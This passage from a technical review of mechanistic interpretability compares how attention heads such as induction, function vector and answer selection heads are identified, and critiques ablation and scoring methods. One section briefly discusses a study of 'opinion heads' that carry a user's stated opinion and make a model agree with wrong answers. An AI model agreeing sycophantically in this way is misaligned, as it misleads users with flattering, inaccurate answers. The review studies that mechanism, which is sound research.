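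None of this shows that function vector heads use a different mechanism. The ablations show which heads a model needs for few-shot tasks, not how those heads select the tokens they attend to. A head could locate the relevant examples by induction and then pass on the task they demonstrate. It could still rank high for function vectors and low for prefix matching on random tokens, and in these studies it would count as evidence against induction.

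### Heads that change kind during training

Changes during training also suggest how the two kinds of head are related. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight checkpoints of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at about step 16,000. Many of the heads that became function vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function vector scores rose. They found no heads that changed in the other direction.

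They offer two explanations. The one they favour is that induction helps some heads learn the more effective function vector mechanism, which then replaces it. The other is that function vector heads combine induction with something else, so their induction scores would fall because their attention is divided among several functions.

Yin and Steinhardt object to the alternative because few-shot accuracy still drops when they remove only function vector heads without significant induction scores. But they kept only the top 2% of induction heads out of the ablation. They would still have removed a head at the 95th percentile for prefix matching, so the test doesn't isolate heads that do no induction.

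The stepping-stone explanation also has problems. Some function vector heads never had high induction scores. The HAPAX model began to solve similar tasks about as early as an ordinary model, without a sudden growth of induction heads first. The Pythia models' few-shot accuracy began to improve around step 1,000, long before the function vector heads emerged. Induction heads may have supported that early improvement, but the ablations covered only fully trained models, so they did not test this.

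A third possibility is that a head begins to match examples by the role each word plays. Its induction score on random tokens would then fall, because the score only counts matches between identical tokens, but the head would still be doing a kind of induction. One group of researchers believes that heads in a much larger model work this way.

### Rules that apply to any tokens

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied how Llama-3-70B follows a rule that doesn't depend on what the words mean. A prompt might contain the lines "sun key sun" and "cup fox cup", then an unfinished line, "pen map". The rule is ABA, so the next word is "pen". If the first two lines were "sun key key" and "cup fox fox", the rule would be ABB and the next word would be "map". The real prompts used random tokens with a separator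 between them, and no two lines shared a token. The model was right 95% of the time.

The proposed mechanism has three stages:

| Heads | Layers | Where they attend | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction heads | early | from the third item of a line to the identical item before it | the third item's role, such as "same as the first" |
| Symbolic induction heads | middle | from the end of the prompt to the third item of each finished line | the role of the item that should come next |
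| Retrieval heads | late | from the end of the prompt to the item with that role in the unfinished line | the token itself |

To separate roles from tokens, Yang and colleagues used activation patching between two prompts whose right answer is "pen". The first follows the rule ABA and ends with "pen map", while the second follows ABB and ends with "map pen". If a head's output carries the token "pen", moving it from the second prompt to the first should change nothing. If it carries the instruction to repeat the second item, the answer should change to "map". Patching certain heads in the middle layers changed the answer to "map", and these are the symbolic induction heads.

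Removing the top heads of any one kind quickly brought the probability of the right answer close to zero. In the control, the researchers had to remove almost every head in the model to do the same damage. But the control removed the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, which is an easier comparison than removing random heads. The roles weren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the first two kinds of head also contained some information about the particular tokens.

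Yang and colleagues then compared symbolic induction heads with standard induction heads and function vector heads. Across all heads, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of 0.13 with the prefix matching score and 0.82 with the function vector score. They conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same. On this view, a function vector is the result of induction over roles, so passing on a task would be a form of induction.

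The correlation of 0.82 is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers calculated the function vector scores on the same ABA and ABB rules, and both scores measure how much a head's output changes the answer. Any head that mattered for these rules should therefore score high on both. To show that function vector heads in general are symbolic induction heads, the researchers would need to calculate the function vector scores on other tasks, such as antonyms.

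The evidence that these heads do induction is also incomplete. They pass on something abstract, but the results don't show that they match on anything abstract. Under both rules, they attend to the third item of each finished line. A head could find those positions from the separators and line breaks, without any information about roles. Prompts with lines of different lengths would help test this, because the layout would be a less reliable guide to which item the head should read.

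### Relations between pairs of words

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, use the word "induction" more loosely. Their semantic induction heads attend to one word and raise the probability of a related word in the text. For example, a head might attend to "pen" and raise "writing", because a pen is for writing, or "nice", because the text describes the pen as nice.

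They measure this with a relation index. For each related pair, they take the later positions at which a head attends mainly to the first word, with more than 2.2 times as much attention as any other word receives. They convert the head's output into a probability $p_k$ for every token $k$ that has appeared so far, with an average of $\bar p$, and calculate

$$\text{relation index} = \frac{\max(0,\ p_{\text{related}} - \bar p)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ p_k - \bar p)}$$

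An index of 1 means that the related word is the only token in the text so far that the head raises above the average. The final score is an average over positions and pairs. It resembles the copying score, except that it is higher when a head raises a related word instead of the attended one.

Ren and colleagues applied the index to InternLM2-1.8B, a model with 24 layers of 16 heads, on 1,000 passages with labelled relations. They tested three grammatical relations, which link a verb to its subject, a verb to its object, and a word to its modifier. Some heads reached almost 0.3 for subjects and objects, and somewhat less for modifiers. No head reached 0.1 on a baseline that paired each word with the tenth token of the text. They also tested seven relations between things, such as "part of", "used for" and "kind of", and found 5 to 15 heads for each.

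The index only works for pairs of single tokens. To apply it to things with longer names, the researchers replaced each name with a capital letter. But if the related letter comes later in the passage than the attended one, the state at the attended letter can't identify the related letter. A head that raises the right letter may just raise capital letters in general. Comparing the related letter with unrelated letters from the same passage would be a stricter test.

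The timing of the heads' development also suggests that they help the model give the right labels. Ren and colleagues trained a model themselves, and it learned to follow the format of the examples after about 400 steps. It learned to give the right labels after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, around the time when the relation index of many heads began to rise. But other heads' indices rose from the start of training, and a model learns many things in the same period.

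A more basic objection is that the index doesn't require a head to match anything. A head qualifies as a semantic induction head if it attends strongly to "pen", for whatever reason, and then raises the logit of "writing". Such a head is more like an antonym head than an ordinary induction head. The index also can't capture a task such as "give the opposite", which applies to any number of words rather than relating two particular words in a text.

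### Separating the task from the word

Translation requires both a word and a task, so it can be used to compare heads that pass on words with heads that pass on tasks. Feucht and colleagues patched the outputs of function vector heads in Llama-2-7b from a French-English prompt into a German-Russian one. The model then tended to translate the German word into English instead of Russian. Patching concept heads instead changes which word is translated but leaves the output language the same.

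The contrast is less clear than this suggests. In the other combination reported for function vector heads, patching from a Spanish-Italian prompt into a Japanese-Chinese one didn't switch the answer to Italian. Concept patching worked worst in the combination where function vector patching worked better.

So the only successful switch was into English, the main language in the model's training data. The patch may have carried an instruction to write in English, or it may have only disrupted the instruction to write in Russian, so that the model defaulted to English. Patching from a French-Spanish prompt would help to distinguish the two explanations.

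In both Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b, the head with the highest concept copying score also has the highest function vector score, by a wide margin. Across all heads, the two scores have a weak positive correlation in each of the four models that Feucht and colleagues studied.

Patching either set in Llama-2-7b therefore includes their shared top head, 14.1, but the two patches change different things. This head may write both the word and the task, in different directions of the residual stream, with the other heads in each set determining which one affects the answer. Patching head 14.1 alone would be a simple way to find out what it contributes. If it does write both, there is no single answer to whether such a head is an induction head or a function vector head.

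### A mechanism or an attention pattern

In the original circuit, "induction" describes both where a head attends and why. Function vector heads and symbolic induction heads attend to similar places, at least in prompts with a regular layout, but the experiments don't establish why, so for these heads the name so far describes only an attention pattern.

Passing on a task rather than a token doesn't rule these heads out as induction heads. Concept heads don't copy tokens either, and Olah's version of the circuit allows a head to copy any feature of the position it attends to. At "cold" in the list of opposites, one such feature could be "opposite of the word before". An earlier layer would have to bring information about "hot" to that position, much as a previous-token head does. A later head could then find "cold" by matching and copy the feature to the end of the prompt. The symbol abstraction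 heads in Llama-3-70B are some evidence for the first step, since they seem to write at each third item how it relates to the earlier ones, but evidence for the matching step is missing.

A prompt that mixes two tasks could test whether a function vector head matches the current word with earlier ones of the same kind. Suppose the examples are "hot: cold", "France: Paris", "tall: short" and "Japan: Tokyo", and the prompt ends with "big:". Every answer follows a colon, so the layout alone doesn't distinguish them. If the head matches words by kind, it should attend more to "cold" and "short" than to "Paris" and "Tokyo".

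Heads can match in this way, since one that Olsson and colleagues described in 2022 found earlier lines of the same type as the current one. But that head copied labels, and nobody has shown that it passes on tasks. If function vector heads matched in the same way, a single account could cover tokens, meanings and tasks, and the heads would differ only in what they match and copy. If they attended equally to all four answers, they would be collecting information from the examples without induction, and the account would not need to include them.

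## What head scores and ablations can show

Researchers usually name a type of attention head after the test that found it. Induction heads show a certain attention pattern on repeated random tokens, concept heads raise the probability of the second token of a repeated name, and function vector heads restore performance on a task when its examples are shuffled. These names may mark real divisions in the model, or they may reflect the choice of prompts and scores, in which case a different test would sort the same heads differently.

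Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, looked for function vector heads in Gemma-2-2B in two ways. One was the patching score of Todd and colleagues. The other takes the heads whose average output on a task's prompts differs most from what their behaviour on ordinary text would predict. For each of six tasks, the two lists of ten heads had only two or three in common. The researchers then added the chosen heads' average outputs to prompts without examples and measured accuracy:

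| Task | Heads chosen by patching | Heads chosen by difference from ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 57% | 79% |
| Capital cities | 91% | 1% |
| Past tense | 47% | 96% |
| Country to language | 27% | 40% |
| Country to currency | 7% | 0% |
| English to French | 0% | 38% |

Each list works on tasks where the other fails, so neither is simply wrong. In the larger GPT-J, the lists shared four to seven heads and worked about equally well. These abilities aren't artifacts of the scores, since the patching heads can make Gemma output the right capital. But in Gemma, the choice of score largely determines which heads get the name.

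### Attending is not copying

The prefix-matching score depends only on a head's QK circuit, so a high score doesn't show that the head copies what it attends to. Several high-scoring heads in the HAPAX model made the token they attended to less likely.

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, found that leaving out the output side has a practical cost. They wanted to know which training texts make an induction head develop, and worked with Pythia models of 14 to 160 million parameters. They gave each text $z$ an influence score:

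$$I(z) = -\nabla L(z)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla f$$

Here $L(z)$ is the model's loss on the text $z$, $f$ measures how well the head does induction, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss with respect to the head's weights. A positive score means that training on the text should increase $f$. In the main version, $f$ is the amount by which the head directly raises the logits of the tokens it should copy. In another version, $f$ is only the prefix-matching score. Retraining models with extra copies of the highest-scoring texts had a weaker effect on the induction head when the texts were chosen by the prefix-matching version.

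The study mostly measures a head's development by its prefix-matching score. If it did so here too, the copying measure was better than the attention measure even at finding texts that improve attention. That would make sense, because training strengthens prefix matching only when copying the attended token improves the prediction.

Chen and colleagues also followed one induction head in the smallest model and measured how much removing it lowered the logit of the right token in random sequences of the form "A B C ... A B". This effect changed in step with the prefix-matching score during training, including when they altered the training data. So for a head already known to copy, the attention score is still a good guide to how the copying develops. But when two different heads are compared, the one with the higher attention score doesn't necessarily copy more.

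Checking the copying score as well makes the test stricter. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* used both scores to test whether its "opinion heads" are induction heads. These heads carry a user's stated opinion to the end of the prompt and make the model more likely to agree with a wrong answer. They did not score high on either measure, so the paper concludes that they are not typical induction heads.

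That conclusion is reasonable for token induction, but the scores can't rule out the other variants. Mostly the same heads carried the opinion when the user described an answer without using any of its words, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Copying the meaning might help in that case, even though the answer's tokens aren't there to copy. A head that copies meanings could easily have a low copying score, as the translation head in Olsson and colleagues' study did. Feucht and colleagues' concept copying test would be a better way to check whether any opinion heads are concept heads.

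### Random tokens against ordinary text

Random tokens are useful because a model can't predict them from what it learned in training, so only the repetition in the prompt can help. But they lack the meanings, sounds and roles that fuzzy induction depends on, so a head that matches only on those will score close to zero.

Measuring the score on ordinary text fixes this only if the definition of a match also changes. Luger and colleagues calculate an induction score on ordinary text, but it still doesn't count the poetry head's attention from "gleam" to the line break after "dream".

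Ordinary text has a different drawback, which is that long exact repeats are uncommon in it. Adler and colleagues measured how this affects the heads of GPT-2 small. They first calculated how much attention each head pays, on average over a large body of web text, from one kind of token to another. Given the tokens in a particular text, these averages predict what the head will write. With $s$ as the current token and $t$ running over the different tokens in the text, the prediction $\hat z$ and the head's deviation from it are

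$$\hat z = \sum_t \hat A_{st}\, \mu_t, \qquad D = 1 - \cos(z, \hat z)$$

where $z$ is what the head actually writes, $\hat A_{st}$ is the expected share of attention on tokens of type $t$, and $\mu_t$ is the average vector that the head takes from such tokens. The prediction ignores word order, so a head that uses the order of this particular text should deviate from it.

On ordinary text, the induction heads' deviations were in the bottom third of the model's 144 heads. When the researchers presented the same kind of text twice in a row, deviation rose most in four heads that do induction, by between 0.48 and 0.64. Someone who looked only at ordinary text could easily have missed them. Low deviation means that a head's output is predictable, not that it is small, so it doesn't prove that these heads are idle on ordinary text. But a head that puts its attention on the first token when it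 finds no match would be very predictable.

A second ranking in the same study first averages each head's output over all the texts in which a given token occurs, then compares that average with the prediction. This ranking picks out three induction heads, in 9th, 15th and 17th place. Two of the four heads that responded most to repetition, 5.1 and 7.2, still fall outside the top twenty, so a ranking on ordinary text can also miss relevant heads.

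The same table shows that the cut-off for a random-token score affects which heads count as induction heads. GPT-2's clearest induction heads score above 0.9 for prefix matching. Name movers, the heads that copy "Mary" in the sentences about Mary and John, score between 0.15 and 0.45. With the threshold of 0.3 used in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, three of the five name movers listed would count as induction heads.

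Evidence also suggests that tests on random tokens and ordinary text identify some of the same structure. Across the heads of Pythia-160M, the correlation between the random-token score and the ordinary-text deviation was close to zero early in training. It rose to 0.71 when induction heads formed, then fell somewhat as other heads began to use context in different ways. Two such different measures would be unlikely to become correlated at that point if induction heads were only a product of the random-token test. In Llama-2-7b, heads that ranked as important for induction in Feucht and colleagues' tests also attended to repeated words in the English sentences that Boguraev and colleagues wrote.

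Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, report closer agreement in SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7b further trained on speech. The model reads a sentence and produces speech tokens for it, each covering 25 milliseconds of sound. They scored every head on repeated random tokens, then on real prompts for this task, where they measured attention from each token to the tokens that followed its earlier occurrences. The two sets of scores were distributed similarly across the heads, although the paper gives no figure for the agreement.

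This is compatible with the GPT-2 results because the prompts contain much more repetition than ordinary prose. Speech tokens recur often, and every demonstration has the same format. Both scores count only exact matches, so their agreement shows that random tokens can identify the heads that match exact tokens in a real task, but not whether they can identify heads that match loosely.

### The answer selection head

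The answer selection head doesn't stand out in token-based tests, and researchers found it another way. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and the model chose B. An earlier attribution graph had shown only that features for "B" in the list led to the answer "B", which doesn't explain why the model didn't choose A or C.

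The researchers suspected that the model marks "1945" with a "correct answer" feature and also moves the label "B" there, so that a later head can find the mark and copy the label. QK attribution supported this. The heads involved preferred positions with "correct answer" features in general, and more strongly when the model was about to answer a multiple-choice question. To test the mechanism, they weakened the feature at the tokens of option B and strengthened it at those of A or C, but only in the heads' keys. They report that the results confirmed the mechanism.

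Luger and colleagues looked at the passages of ordinary text where one "answer selection head" attends most strongly, and none was a multiple-choice question, though the name is fair based on this prompt. In the examples they examined, the head always copied what it found at the attended position, much as an induction head does, but what it matched varied. It found the relevant label in a sentiment task and the relevant speaker in a dialogue. They now describe it as helping the model repeat earlier content by identifying what the text is about to mention.

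The first study correctly described what the head did on its prompt, but the prompt made one use of the head look like its whole purpose. The same could be true of the "answer retrieval heads" that researchers identified with multiple-choice questions in the sycophancy study. Swapping the labels of two options was a good way to check that these heads followed the answer and not its letter, but it can't show what the heads do on other text, such as a novel or a computer program.

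The answer selection head is harder to classify as having one function or many. The features it matches in a multiple-choice question never occur together with those it matches in a sentiment task, which suggests separate functions. But its key weights treat many "relevant content" features alike. In the head that links the two halves of a year, by contrast, the features the weights treat most like a year feature are all about years.

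Luger and colleagues therefore think the answer selection head probably has one function, though so far they have only a small sample in which everything fits a loose pattern. They can't test the idea properly because "attends to whatever the model has marked as relevant" doesn't specify in advance what counts as marked. If the head attended to an unexpected word, one could always say that word must have been marked too. With a sharper description, the researchers could check every passage in a dataset, or have another model do so, and note each exception.

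Researchers could make the description more precise by fixing a list of "relevant content" features from one set of passages and using it to predict where the head attends in another. Accurate predictions would support the description, but failures on dialogue, for example, would be evidence against the head having a single function.

### When other heads compensate

Ablation measures how much worse a model performs without a component, which can be less than the component normally contributes. Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit of the right token. Head B adds nothing while A is working, but if A's output is missing, B attends to the same place and adds 2.5. (The numbers are invented.)

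| Removed | Loss if other heads can respond | Loss if other heads' attention is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 3 | 3 |

Suppose head B takes over when head A is removed. Removing one head at a time then makes A look minor and B look irrelevant, although together they account for the whole effect. Freezing attention forces the other heads to attend where they did in the intact model. This prevents B from taking over, so removing A reveals its full contribution.

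Kamath and colleagues saw signs of this in their "Aunt Sally" experiment. They needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from repeating "Sally" when they froze the attention of all the other heads. They suggest that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a head in a later layer starts to, which they call the "hydra" effect.

The result shows that other heads' attention responds to the intervention, but not that those heads take over the copying. Copy suppression could produce part of this result. When earlier heads stop predicting "Sally", a head that suppresses copied words has less to suppress, so it pushes "Sally" down less. McDougall and colleagues saw this in GPT-2 small when they removed the heads that copy names. Freezing attention would block this response too. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to check which heads change their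 attention and whether those heads raise or lower the logit of "Sally".

Freezing attention patterns hides the role of previous-token heads and any others that work by changing where later heads attend, so it isn't always the better method. The unfrozen test measures what the model loses after it has adjusted to the ablation, while the frozen test measures what the component contributes when attention is fixed. A large difference between the two results shows that changes in attention affect the outcome.

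Heads can also change roles during training. Chen and colleagues altered the training data that most affected one induction head, then measured the scores of all the heads. In the 14-million-parameter model, no score changed by more than about 0.1, and most moved in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, one head's induction score fell by 0.26 while those of other heads rose. The researchers observed this in a few heads and leave the explanation open. If it holds more widely, a model's ability to perform induction is more stable than the set of heads that perform it.

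They also found that the training texts that most helped one induction head in the smallest model helped its other induction heads too, and had about a tenth as much influence on most other heads. Part of this difference is expected, because the influence score measures copying on repeated tokens, which most other heads do little of. But when the researchers retrained the model with the texts chosen for one induction head added or removed, the scores of the other induction heads also changed. The induction heads therefore seem to share a cause in the training data, which is a better reason to treat them as a real category than a shared score is.

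### What a fair comparison of units would report

Most researchers who propose a unit (a head, a group of heads, a feature or a piece of the weights) test it on their own prompts with their own measure. To compare the units, they would need to apply the same tests to all of them.

A unit should be tested on different prompts from the ones used to choose it, because in a model with 1,024 heads, some will look important on a small set of prompts by luck. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports that eight of the ten strongest opinion heads were also in the top ten when the questions had no options, when the user gave the opinion in a second turn, and when the user only described the answer. The overlap fell to four when the user just asked "Are you sure?" So the name "opinion head" fits several ways of stating an opinion, but it doesn't cover everything that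 makes a model give in. The answer selection head shows why units should also be tested on ordinary text.

Controls should remove as much of the model as the main test does. Pouw and colleagues removed 50 prefix-matching heads from SpiritLM and, in a separate test, 50 random ones. Only the first removal greatly reduced the model's ability to learn the speech task from examples. The 50 best heads for speech and the 50 best for text had 25 in common. Removing the 25 heads found only in the speech set did more harm than removing the 25 found only in the text set, so the damage depended on what the heads match and not just on how many were removed.

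Removing equal numbers of units doesn't give a fair comparison when the units are of different kinds, because a head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 dimensions and a feature writes in only one. It would be fairer to remove units of each kind until the loss on text without repetition had risen by the same amount, then compare how much induction was left. Wang's deletion of two directions in Pythia-6.9B would do poorly on this test, since it ruined the model's predictions in general.

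A good control also rules out the simplest alternative explanation. Chen and colleagues worried that their method only found texts with repeated phrases, so they built a comparison set with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, matched for subject area and predictability. The texts chosen by influence still had a stronger effect than the comparison set.

The hardest requirement is to predict new cases. The year head failed this test because its strong attention stopped earlier than single examples had suggested. The same-set head passed on sentences written for the test, but many of its examples in ordinary text don't clearly fit the rule. A unit could do well on one kind of new case and badly on another, so a study should report results on both.

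Comparisons of predictions should also account for how much freedom each description has to fit the data. The matching rule that D'Angelo and colleagues tested has two adjustable numbers, while a dictionary may supply millions of features, enough for a researcher to find some combination that fits almost any attention pattern after seeing it. Researchers could instead use each description to predict in advance where a head will attend and what the model will copy, on passages not used to build it. The larger description would then benefit from its size only if the extra detail were right.
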